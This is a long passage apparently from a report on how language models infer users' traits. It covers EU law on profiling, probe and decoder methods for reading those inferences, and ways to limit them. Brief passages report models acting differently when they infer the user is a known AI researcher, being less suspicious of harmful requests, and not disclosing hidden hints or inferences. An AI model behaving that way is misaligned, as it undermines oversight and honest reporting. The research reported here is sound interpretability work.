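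If Article 22 does apply, a selfie isn't a sufficient remedy. Software usually estimates the age in the photograph too, so a young-looking 19-year-old may be misclassified as a minor both times. An identity document will solve the problem for most people, but the GDPR also requires a way to reach a person who can change the result.

### The AI Act and the profiling paradox

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the concept of profiling for a different purpose, which is to help decide which AI systems are "high-risk" (Article 6). It takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR (Article 3(52)). Annex III lists the sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit and certain kinds of insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design for human oversight.

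A system intended for one of the uses listed in those areas is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work a human has already completed. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A recruitment tool that only puts CVs into a common format could therefore qualify for the exception, but not if it also estimates how reliable each applicant is, even if the recruiter makes every decision.

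In *From Categorical to Contextual*, Nannini (2025) argues that this creates a "profiling paradox". The GDPR defines profiling broadly to give people rights over their data, whereas the AI Act is supposed to regulate according to risk. A credit-scoring system that controls access to loans and a music service that suggests songs both evaluate people in the GDPR's sense. Nannini argues that using the same test in both laws confuses processing data with influencing people and puts the same burden on helpful personalization as on harmful manipulation. It may also encourage companies to replace openly personalized systems with opaque ones that don't profile.

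The music example falls outside the profiling clause, which applies only to systems that Annex III already covers, and suggesting songs isn't on that list. ChatGPT doesn't become high-risk by remembering that a user likes jazz, or even that she worries about money. But if a bank turns a general-purpose model into a tool for assessing borrowers, Annex III covers the tool and the bank takes on a provider's duties.

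The paradox is more convincing inside the listed areas. A tutoring program evaluates a pupil when it works out which fractions the pupil finds difficult and picks the next exercise accordingly. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer a student's learning, so the program is high-risk and cannot qualify for an exception, even though a mistake may waste only five minutes of the pupil's time. One can defend the rule by arguing that small evaluations add up over a school career and that a fixed rule is harder to evade than a case-by-case test, but it will still sometimes catch systems that do little harm.

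Nannini proposes that courts interpret "significant risk" by considering how much weight a system's output carries, whether people can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is, and how much control users have. Those are sensible factors, but under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles is "always" high-risk. Reinterpreting the general threshold can't change that classification, because the profiling clause already excludes such a system from the exception.

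A court has more room to interpret "profiling" itself. Under the influence reading, almost any adaptive product in a listed area loses the exception, while the aim reading lets a tool that only adopts a user's vocabulary keep it. The aim reading would also reduce the incentive to build opaque systems, since it doesn't require a written assessment.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the recruiter who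 makes her own choice after reading a chatbot's rating could still have to explain the rating's role to the applicant.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 may change soon. The European Commission proposed a new version on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" on one of the three existing grounds. It would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

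EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Automated decisions outside the three grounds would still be unlawful, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. But courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might interpret the conditions of a permission more generously. The change to the contract ground matters more. At present, someone rejected by a lender's software can argue that the automated decision wasn't necessary because an employee could have assessed the application, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

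The EDPB (2026) and the EDPS issued a joint opinion on the package on 11 February. According to White, they objected to the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, were initially reluctant to change Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi welcomed an early Council compromise that left the article unchanged.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, revises the amendment. It restores the "right not to be subject to a decision" and keeps the wider contract ground, as well as the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. A recital adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A lender that could assess the nurse equally well from her income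 and debts should therefore not read her chatbot conversations.

Other parts of that draft matter for chatbots. It creates an exception for sensitive data that remain incidentally in an AI system, but a recital excludes sensitive data that people provide while using the system, so a company couldn't use the exception to cover what users type about their health. The draft also lets companies refuse requests for access to data if they can demonstrate an abusive intention. The Commission had wanted to allow refusals when people used the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. That could have let companies refuse applicants like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, who may care less about data protection than about getting the contract.

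The member states didn't adopt the June draft straight away. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT, reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time. The member states agreed on a position on 21 October, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The wording on Article 22 may have changed between June and October, and White's account of the agreement doesn't mention the article.

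The October position also has a new Article 88bis on using personal data for AI. The privacy campaign group noyb complains in *AI* that the article would make such use lawful almost automatically. Even if noyb is right, the article would only help a company establish the legal basis that all processing needs. A chatbot company that made automated decisions about loans would still have to satisfy Article 22.

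The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two of its committees share responsibility for the package, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs have proposed to the parts on data protection and online privacy. Negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament has agreed on its position. Until a new law applies, companies have to follow the existing Article 22 as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

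## Detecting a user model inside a language model

A matched-pair test can show that the nurse's wording made the investment advice she received more cautious, but not that the model guessed her age or sex. Anyone with access to the model's activations can look for such a guess directly, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a user trait from those activations.

### How a linear probe works

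To build a probe for age, researchers go through four steps:

1. Run the model on many conversations and record its activations at one point in each, usually the last token.
2. Label each conversation with the user's age group.
3. Train the classifier on most of the conversations, adjusting its weights until its predictions fit the labels.
4. Test it on the remaining conversations.

With two age groups, the probe computes

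p(over 50) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A small current model has about 4,000 activations per token at each layer, but three are enough for an example. Suppose training produces weights of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and a constant of −1.0, and the nurse's message produces activations of 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0. The sum is

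1.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1.0) + 0.9 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0

and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% probability that she is over 50. For a user with activations of −0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, the sum is −1.02 and the probability is about 27%.

Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the user's age from the activations by itself, much as it could from the text. Its success would not show that the model had worked out the age.

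### The first probes for user traits

The starting point for this research is a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues. They built probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model whose weights anyone can download. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given trait, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 labelled conversations per trait.

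Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. "Reading" probes used the activations after an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", which prompts the model to guess, and were right 94% to 98% of the time. "Control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, and were right 91% to 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues took these results as evidence that the language model builds an internal model of its user. The control probes are closer to ordinary use, because nobody adds a sentence about the nurse's age when she asks about her savings.

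### A classifier that saw only the words

In October 2026 Pranjal Garg reanalysed these probes in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained a new classifier using only counts of the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without a language model. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Trait | Always the commonest group | Words only | Reading probe | Control probe |
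|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

Allowing for chance, the reading probes did no better than the word counts, and the control probes scored slightly lower on all four traits. The word counts performed almost the same when they used only the user's half of each conversation, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote. This is unsurprising, since GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were instructed to write like people with those traits.

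Some of the clues may come from the writing style of the model that played the user. Garg concludes that they do, because accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status when Garg trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. The conclusion is less convincing for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 77%. Those conversations may contain fewer clues to gender.

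Garg's general proposal is to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is what simple inputs, such as word counts, already predict. The ceiling is the best prediction that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalized score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the reading probe scored 0.94 and the floor is 0.92. Nobody can measure the ceiling here, so Garg sets it to 1, which leaves a headroom of 0.08:

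U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

Garg reports a U of 0.27, from unrounded figures, which would suggest that the probe recovered about a quarter of what the words left unexplained. But the estimate of the floor is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.94. U would be about 0.45 if the floor were 0.89 and zero if it were 0.94. Because U is so unstable when the headroom is small, Garg relies on the raw comparison for these four traits.

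Other probes pass the same test comfortably. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 models represent the locations of places around the world. The spelling of a place name explains 61% of the variation in the coordinates, and the probe on the largest model explains 91%, so U is 0.30/0.39, or about 0.77.

The reanalysis shows that the 2024 accuracy figures cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat holds a user model, but it does not show that the model lacks one. A probe would score 98% on age if the model had combined the clues into a general notion of the user's age, but it could also do so if the activations merely preserved the clues. Researchers cannot tell the two apart using these conversations, because word counts alone come close to a perfect score.

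Separating them requires test conversations in which the words learned in training no longer help. One could train both classifiers on users who write "I'm 58" or "I'm 23", and test them on users who write "I left school in 1986" or "my flatmates and I have exams next week". The word classifier would probably do little better than chance. If the probe still worked, the model must have connected these phrases with something they share. Garg found this pattern with probes for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons between numbers, the word classifier got 49% of statements about Spanish translations right, and the probes got 97%.

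### Probes on real conversations

When real people write the conversations, probes do much worse. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using the real conversations from their advice experiment. In some later layers, the probes nearly always beat both random guessing and a baseline that always chose the most common group. But the best F1 scores, averaged so that each group counted equally, were around 0.40 when the probe had to choose among all groups. They were around 0.70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would get about 0.50.

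The activations contain some information about who is writing, but a linear probe recovers little of it from one conversation. The probe was compared with guessing, not with word counts, so its success may come from the wording.

Labels can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on introductions such as "I am a 16-year-old". Accuracy reached 100% in all three models, which is unremarkable because the introductions state the answer. The probes are more informative after several rounds of conversation about neutral subjects such as bread and films. After six rounds, the probes were still right more than 90% of the time in Llama, while accuracy for age fell to 67% in OLMo. This suggests the models differ in how long they keep a stated trait readily available.

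### Decoded, represented, used

A detector can support three different claims about the nurse's age, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Her age can be decoded | A probe predicts age better than guessing does, on new conversations |
| The model represents her age | The probe also beats a words-only classifier, and still works when users reveal their age in different ways |
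| The model uses her age | Changing or removing that information inside the model changes the answer, and an equally large random change does not |

The first claim is easy to satisfy, because the activations have to encode the user's wording anyway. They can't contain more information about her age than the text does. Saying that the model represents her age therefore means that it has combined scattered clues into a form it could apply to many questions.

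Only the third claim bears directly on the GDPR's phrase about using personal data "to evaluate" someone. If her age can be decoded, a company with a probe could assess her, but running the chatbot is not itself an assessment, just as keeping her letters is not the same as estimating her age from them. If the model represents her age, it contains something like a guess, but the guess may have no effect. If the guess changes the advice she gets, that satisfies the influence reading. The aim reading requires more, but a regulator then has a specific fact to ask the company about, whereas decodability is true of almost any competent language model.

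Yan and colleagues come closest to this kind of evidence with their film recommendations. For each pair of conversations, they measured how much the demographic hints changed the activations, relative to the size of the activations for the bare request:

s = size of ΔA / size of A(request alone)

They took this measurement at the layers that carried the hint's effect, which they found by activation patching. In this technique, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes to match. Across 50 pairs, a larger s went with a larger change in the recommendations, and the highest correlation among the 45 combinations of model and hint was 0.87. For hints that the user was Black, which shifted the recommendations in all five models, the correlations with the change in the films' plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. Hints that the user was white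 did not shift the recommendations, and their correlations never exceeded 0.34.

This is good evidence that the models used the hints, but weaker evidence that they used race, because ΔA also includes the effect of the topic.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues re-examine the question in several open models. They acknowledge that other differences between conversations can easily be mistaken for an inferred trait, and they propose experimental procedures to address this. They also use causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a cue affects the answer through particular activations. Their results suggest that the user model influences responses. Garg's reanalysis concerns the accuracy of the 2024 probes and does not affect this result.

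If researchers push a model's activations hard towards "elderly" and its advice becomes more cautious, they have shown that the model can act on age. But the nurse needs to know whether it did so in her conversation, where nobody altered the activations. Removing the age information from her conversation and checking whether the advice changes is a more informative test for her.

### Reading the model's own guess

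Most probes predict who the user is, or is supposed to be. But if a chatbot takes the 58-year-old nurse for a man of 30, that wrong guess may affect the advice it gives her. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore try to recover what the model takes the user to be, whether or not it is correct.

They start by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the author of a conversation, such as which income group the person belongs to, and record the probability it gives each option. They then run two frozen copies of the model. The first copy reads the conversation, and a trained component compresses its activations from about 4,000 numbers to 128:

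v = A × h

where h is the list of activations and A is the trained component. The second copy never sees the conversation. It gets only the question, while another trained component adds v to its activations. Training adjusts the two components until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the model gave after reading the conversation. Since v is the only route by which the second copy can learn anything about the user, v must contain whatever the model needs for its guesses.

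Holmov and colleagues did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 58,000 conversations and prompts. They covered 13 attributes, from gender and income to how much the user trusts AI. Probes on the 128 numbers predicted the model's own guesses with average F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 to 0.72 for probes on the full activations. The numbers also had some causal effect. In Llama, changing v flipped the targeted guess in 78% of trials, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size.

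The same changes also flipped 37% of guesses about attributes the researchers had not targeted. If editing the nurse's apparent sex changed the advice she received, the real cause might be that the edit also changed her apparent income.

A more basic problem is that the researchers made the model guess, as in most of the accuracy tests. The options for gender were male, female and non-binary, with no option for "can't tell". Holmov and colleagues also estimate that only about 20% of the user representation that the method reads is specific to the individual. The rest is a default user common to all users, whom the models describe as a middle-income European man, though with little confidence. A readout of "male, European, middle-income" may therefore mean that the model has inferred nothing about this person.

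Their results also show that a probe can fail badly outside its training data. They trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue, similar to the introductions in *Reading Between the Prompts*. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts of that kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Besides style, the two tests differ in what counts as the correct answer, which is the cue in the first and the model's own guess in the second. Still, a company that checked its probe only on stated traits could be badly wrong about what its model infers in practice.

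### Detectors that answer in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so probing will miss a model's guess that a user is "anxious about money" unless someone thinks to build a probe for it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed a more flexible method in *LatentQA*. They trained a second language model, called a decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers, so that it can answer open-ended questions about what the activations contain.

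Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained such decoders to find user models in Llama 3.1. They judge a decoder against the model's "revealed belief", which they get by asking the model a question whose answer depends on the trait. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. A good decoder must agree with such behaviour, and edits that change the decoder's answer should also change the behaviour. This is a sensible standard for the third claim because it tests what the model does with a trait. Choi and colleagues add that meeting it doesn't guarantee that a decoder has found the model's "true" representation, which may not be well defined.

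On real conversations from the PRISM dataset, their decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they simply asked the model. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, as expected if it reads that belief. But the result covers only gender, in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Many test questions were also biased. When asked for a story about the user, for example, the model nearly always made the main character female, whoever the user was. Only two requests worked well enough, one for an invented Wikipedia infobox and one for an obituary, and neither resembles a question about savings.

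A later method, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), limits the decoder to a small number of active concepts, which people can inspect along with its answer. It identifies user attributes accurately and does better overall than LatentQA and asking the model directly. It also reveals things that models fail to report about themselves, such as having used a secret hint.

Anthropic has applied a related method to its own commercial models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Omitting something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so training rewards informative descriptions. Researchers do not have to choose questions beforehand, and the descriptions mention traits such as the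 user's gender or occupation when the context allows a guess.

One of their cases resembles inferring a user's national origin. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote to it entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

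The training data explain why the model would look for signs of a user's "real" language. They also fit a simpler explanation, in which certain phrases trigger a Russian reply without the model representing who the user is. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which favours the first explanation but is also possible under the second.

These descriptions also often contain false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. A reader can check that claim against the text, but can't check a claim about what the model has inferred about the user this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and claims that recur across several tokens more than isolated ones. By that standard, a single description reading "user anxious about money" would be a reason to investigate further,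 but weak evidence that the model had inferred this.

### Who can look inside

All of these methods require the model's activations. A provider has them for its own models, and anyone with enough computing power can get them for open ones. The nurse can't get them for a closed commercial chatbot, even with an access request. Asking the chatbot would not help much either. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek et al.) cites work by Kantharuban and others in which models did not report their implicit personalization when asked.

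Outside researchers can still learn a good deal from matched-pair tests and other studies of behaviour. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can act differently when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. They may report less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The models can infer who the user is from an email address that the software puts in the context, or sometimes from writing style alone. According to Holmov and colleagues, they rarely mention this inference.

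Unlike the nurse, a data protection authority can order a company to provide information and give access to its equipment under Article 58 of the GDPR. It could therefore demand the results of any probes the company has run, but a company that had never run any would have no results to hand over. The authority could also study an open model as a stand-in, though the findings might not apply to the company's model. When Holmov and colleagues transferred user representations from one open model to another, the second model adopted the first one's guess in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two disagreed, compared with 30% for a random mapping. The models represent users in partly similar ways, but the similarity is not enough to prove what a particular commercial chatbot inferred about a particular person.

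### Whether the detector profiles the user

If the company runs its age probe on the nurse's conversation and attaches "73% likely to be over 50" to her account, it has used personal data to predict something about her, with a probe built for that purpose. This is profiling under the aim and verdict readings, and also under the influence reading if the score changes what she gets. A company that tests whether its chatbot profiles users could therefore start profiling them itself.

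The company might reply that it is assessing its model, not the nurse. That is a good argument if the test is designed to assess only the model. For example, the company could run the probe on 10,000 conversations, record only how often the model's advice changes with apparent age, and delete the individual scores. This resembles the statistical overview of customers in the Working Party's guidelines. The argument fails if the company stores the scores with users' names.

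Even though a method like Belief Self-Distillation reads the model's estimate of a user's trait rather than the trait itself, that estimate is still her personal data, just as the examiner's comments in *Nowak* were the candidate's. Holmov and colleagues warn that their method could be misused to profile users, and that nobody should base decisions about individuals on it.

A detector can pick up user traits even when it is used for another purpose. In Anthropic's work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their method on randomly selected conversations from users who had opted in to having their data used for training. They were looking for signs that the model suspected a test, not evaluating the users, but the descriptions their method produces can also mention a user's gender or occupation. A company using such a method can reduce the risk by saving only the answer to its own question and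 deleting the descriptions.

Article 9 sets a stricter rule for sensitive traits. A company that runs a probe for religion or ethnicity on real users needs explicit consent or another exception, even if it only wants to check for discrimination. Synthetic users would avoid the legal problem, but the 2024 probes were hard to interpret because they relied on synthetic conversations. Volunteers who report their own traits and agree to the test are a better choice, although they may not write like everyone else.

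Detection can be lawful even when it counts as profiling, and a short, well-protected test is much easier to justify than permanent monitoring. Users have good reason to want the test's time limit and protections in writing, because a probe used to check for age bias could later be used, unchanged, to select advertisements.

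## Limiting what a model infers and uses

A company that wants its chatbot to rely less on guesses about users can change the model's training, the text before the model reads it, the activations while the model runs, the finished answer, or the notes the chatbot keeps afterwards. Users can change some of these too.

### Rewriting the question

The simplest way to keep a trait from a model is to leave it out of the prompt. Dash and colleagues, who audited ChatGPT's saved memories, built a tool called Attribution Shield to help users leave out such details. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that information is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool runs on open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, which learned from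 rewrites by GPT-4o.

The researchers report that over 94% of the rewrites prevented attribution. They tested about 36 queries that had led ChatGPT to save a memory, and GPT-4o judged whether each query or its rewrite attributed less to the user's own actions. It chose the rewrite 94.4% of the time for the fine-tuned version of the tool, and every time for a version that learned from ten examples in its prompt. The rewrites therefore sound less personal, but the researchers did not check whether ChatGPT would still have saved a memory. Even when reworded, a question about quitting cannabis sent from a signed-in account is still a fairly good hint that the user uses cannabis.

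To measure usefulness, Dash and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answer to each rewrite with its original answer. They converted both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have related meanings, and calculated

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two lists and |a| and |b| their lengths. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Answers to the rewrites scored about as high as answers to the original query without the earlier conversation. Either these queries needed no context, or the score misses what context adds.

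Similarity of meaning is a weak measure of usefulness because it mostly reflects a text's topic. "At 58 you can keep most of your savings in shares" and "At 58 you can't keep most of your savings in shares" would probably score high, although they give opposite advice. In one of the researchers' examples, a woman describes her weight, symptoms and blood-sugar result and asks about diabetes. The fine-tuned model rewrites this as a question about diagnosing a user from "their personal data and symptoms". ChatGPT could reply with a page about diabetes without helping her. Two of the researchers also judged the rewrites and found that 87% to 91% preserved usefulness. This is better evidence, but the people who asked the questions would be better judges.

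If the rewriting happens on the chatbot company's servers, the company has already received the original message. Rewriting it on the user's device would avoid this, but models of this size are too large for most phones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, remove identity details only when the answer doesn't need them. Their system finds phrases that state an identity, such as "as a senior", and uses a language model to check whether deleting each one would change the information required. It deletes the irrelevant phrases and answers the rest of the question. The system would keep the nurse's age in her question about investments but would probably delete a mention of her religion.

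They tested this with 18 stated identities, three models and four benchmarks, and measured how far the score for each identity strayed from the average:

bias = average of |score for one identity − average score for all identities|

The system reduced this bias by 77% on average. The bias started small, at under one percentage point in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The largest reduction, 89% on a test of general knowledge, is due in large part to one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose bias fell from 4.5 points to 0.3. The other two models had reductions of 53% and 63% on that test.

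None of this helps in case 2, where the nurse states nothing about herself. To hide her age and sex, the system would have to rewrite her vocabulary and examples, and sometimes the question itself.

### Steering and removal

Developers can also leave the text alone and change the model's activations. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction v to the activations h:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Removal subtracts however much of v the activations contain:

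h' = h − (h·v)v

Here v has length 1, and h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. This sum measures how strongly the activations point along v.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and v = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for "older user". The nurse's message produces (2, 1), so her score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A student's message produces (1, −2), with a score of −1.

| | Before | Steering with α = −2 | Removal |
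|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (2, 1), score 2 | (0.8, −0.6), score 0 | (0.8, −0.6), score 0 |
| Student | (1, −2), score −1 | (−0.2, −3.6), score −3 | (1.6, −1.2), score 0 |

Steering shifts every user's score by the same amount, so a setting that suits the nurse makes the student look even younger. Removal sets both users' scores to zero.

### Removing demographic hints from film recommendations

Yan and colleagues tried removal on their film recommendations. They used GPT-4o to write matched five-turn conversations for 50 scenarios. In the cued version, each user turn contained one hint, such as a food or a hobby. The neutral version kept the topics of the assistant's turns but replaced the hints with filler. The nine conditions covered Black, Asian and white users, men and women, and children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Neither version named the trait, and both ended with the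 same request for five films. Hints that the user was a child changed the recommendations in all five models.

To locate the effect, the researchers patched activations from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. For each model and condition, they ranked the layers by how far patching each one moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the cued run. They then intervened only in the top two to six layers for each of race, gender and age.

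The removal experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and conversations that hinted at two traits at once. Two hints together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. To compute v, the researchers averaged the change that a hint caused across conversations, removed the part shared with the other trait, and scaled the result to length 1.

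GPT-4o labelled each film by the group it was associated with, if any. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of films linked to the targeted trait for five of the 18 settings.

| Model, trait removed (other hint) | Exact removal | Best strength tried | Instruction to ignore the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, race (age) | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, race (gender) | −1.9 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
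| Mistral 7B, gender (race) | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, race (gender) | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, gender (race) | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |

A fall of 13 points means about two thirds of a film fewer per list of five. The "best strength" column needs care, because the researchers multiplied the subtracted part by up to 5. At that strength, the nurse's score in the example would go from 2 to −8, so the method pushes the score far in the opposite direction instead of just removing the trait. Mistral's fall of 16.9 points came at that strength, and exact removal had almost no effect on that model.

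At the best strength, the share of films linked to the targeted trait fell significantly in seven of the 18 settings. In three of those seven, the share linked to the other trait stayed the same. In Qwen's best result, removing race also cut the share of age-related films by about 10 points. But the effect on race was specific to the chosen direction, since a random change of the same size as the exact removal slightly raised the share of race-related films.

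The loss of general ability was fairly small. On 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points with exact removal and 2.8 points at the highest strength. MMLU doesn't measure whether users would like the new recommendations.

### Why removal is hard

In the two-number example, removal left the nurse at (0.8, −0.6) and the student at (1.6, −1.2). They now score the same along v, but along the direction (0.8, −0.6) the nurse scores 1 and the student 2. If older users usually score lower along that direction, a new probe can still tell them from younger users, and later layers of the model can still use the difference.

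A real model has thousands of activations, and age leaves traces in spelling, topics, job titles and mentions of grandchildren. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still recover the trait after removal, and they acknowledge that their method may hide the behaviour without erasing the underlying information. More thorough methods remove everything that a linear classifier could use, but they can leave information that a nonlinear calculation could recover, and language models can perform nonlinear calculations.

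Removing more information about a user's traits also does more damage. Age is closely tied to pensions, so erasing every trace of it could erase part of a question about retirement. A model that ignored a user's style might answer a plain question in jargon. Some adaptation also protects people. For example, a chatbot that can't detect that a child is writing may recommend films for adults. Traits are also entangled inside models. Holmov and colleagues found that editing one inference about the user often changed others.

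Steering works better when there is a known target. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations to counter stereotypes that conflicted with what the user had said. For example, if a user said he was a man and then talked about clothing design, they steered towards "male". By the end, the models rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. Steering also made the models mention that group more often in their answers, and too much steering could reduce an answer to just the group's name.

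The method worked for users who had disclosed the trait but failed for those who had stated nothing, like the nurse in case 2. When the researchers steered towards a "no information" class, the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This may be because the probe had learned the class from plain greetings such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions." The direction may represent such a greeting rather than the absence of any assumption about the user.

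### Telling the model not to guess

An instruction such as "do not guess the user's traits" takes far less work than editing activations, and it can be used with closed models. Panda and colleagues found that such an instruction reduced guessing when models were asked to name a user's traits, but this finding does not cover the models' answers to ordinary questions.

Two other experiments measured the effect on answers. Zhang and colleagues told models not to assume or use the user's identity. Bias fell by 11% on a test of truthfulness, 73% on general knowledge and 10% on ambiguous questions, but rose by 32% on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The 73% drop again comes almost entirely from gpt-oss-20B, since bias on the general knowledge test fell by only about 2% for the other two models taken together.

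In the film experiments, an instruction to ignore demographics reduced the share of films linked to the targeted trait in nine of the 18 settings and raised it in the other nine. The instruction mostly raised the share on Mistral, but on Llama it reduced the share of gender- and age-related films by 5 to 8 percentage points, while removal did not reduce it. Yan and colleagues emphasise that removal did better than the instruction. This was usually true when they measured changes in the films' plots, but the better method for reducing the share of stereotyped films depended on the model.

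So the instruction is unreliable, though not useless. It may sometimes backfire because it puts the word "race" or "gender" into the context, but neither experiment tested that explanation. Neither experiment tested a leading commercial chatbot on financial advice either. A company can reasonably include the instruction, since it takes almost no effort to add, but should run matched-pair tests on its own model before claiming that it works. The instruction may also only stop the model from stating a guess. Holmov and colleagues warn that this may leave the guess's influence in place and make it harder to inspect.

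### Training the model and checking its answers

Developers can build the matched-pair test into training by penalising differences between the model's two answers. In simplified form, the model learns to minimise

loss = error on the task + λ × difference between the paired answers

where λ sets how much the difference counts. This requires no extra work at each reply. However, the model learns from the pairs that somebody thought to include, so training on knitting and rugby may do nothing for gardening. A large λ would also punish differences that users want. Zhang and colleagues list several related methods, including training on preferred and rejected answers, and point out that they take a lot of labelled data and are hard to apply to closed models from outside.

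How developers train a model seems to affect how readily it guesses. In the experiment by Panda and colleagues, larger models did not consistently guess more often than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but guessed the user's education for over 95% of the questions. Similarly, Phi-4-mini and InternLM3-8B guessed gender and race less often than education and wealth. Perhaps developers had trained these models to avoid the traits that bias tests usually cover. If so, a company would need to check the less obvious traits too, and for a chatbot that gives financial advice, wealth is the one most likely to matter.

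The last point at which to intervene is after the model has written its answer but before the user sees it. The system by Zhang and colleagues has an optional final step that adapts the answer's tone or level of explanation to the user. The nurse, for example, could get a simpler explanation of the same funds. The system then checks whether the adaptation changed the meaning and, if it did, gives the user the neutral version. The 77% reduction comes from the earlier steps, so it isn't evidence for this one.

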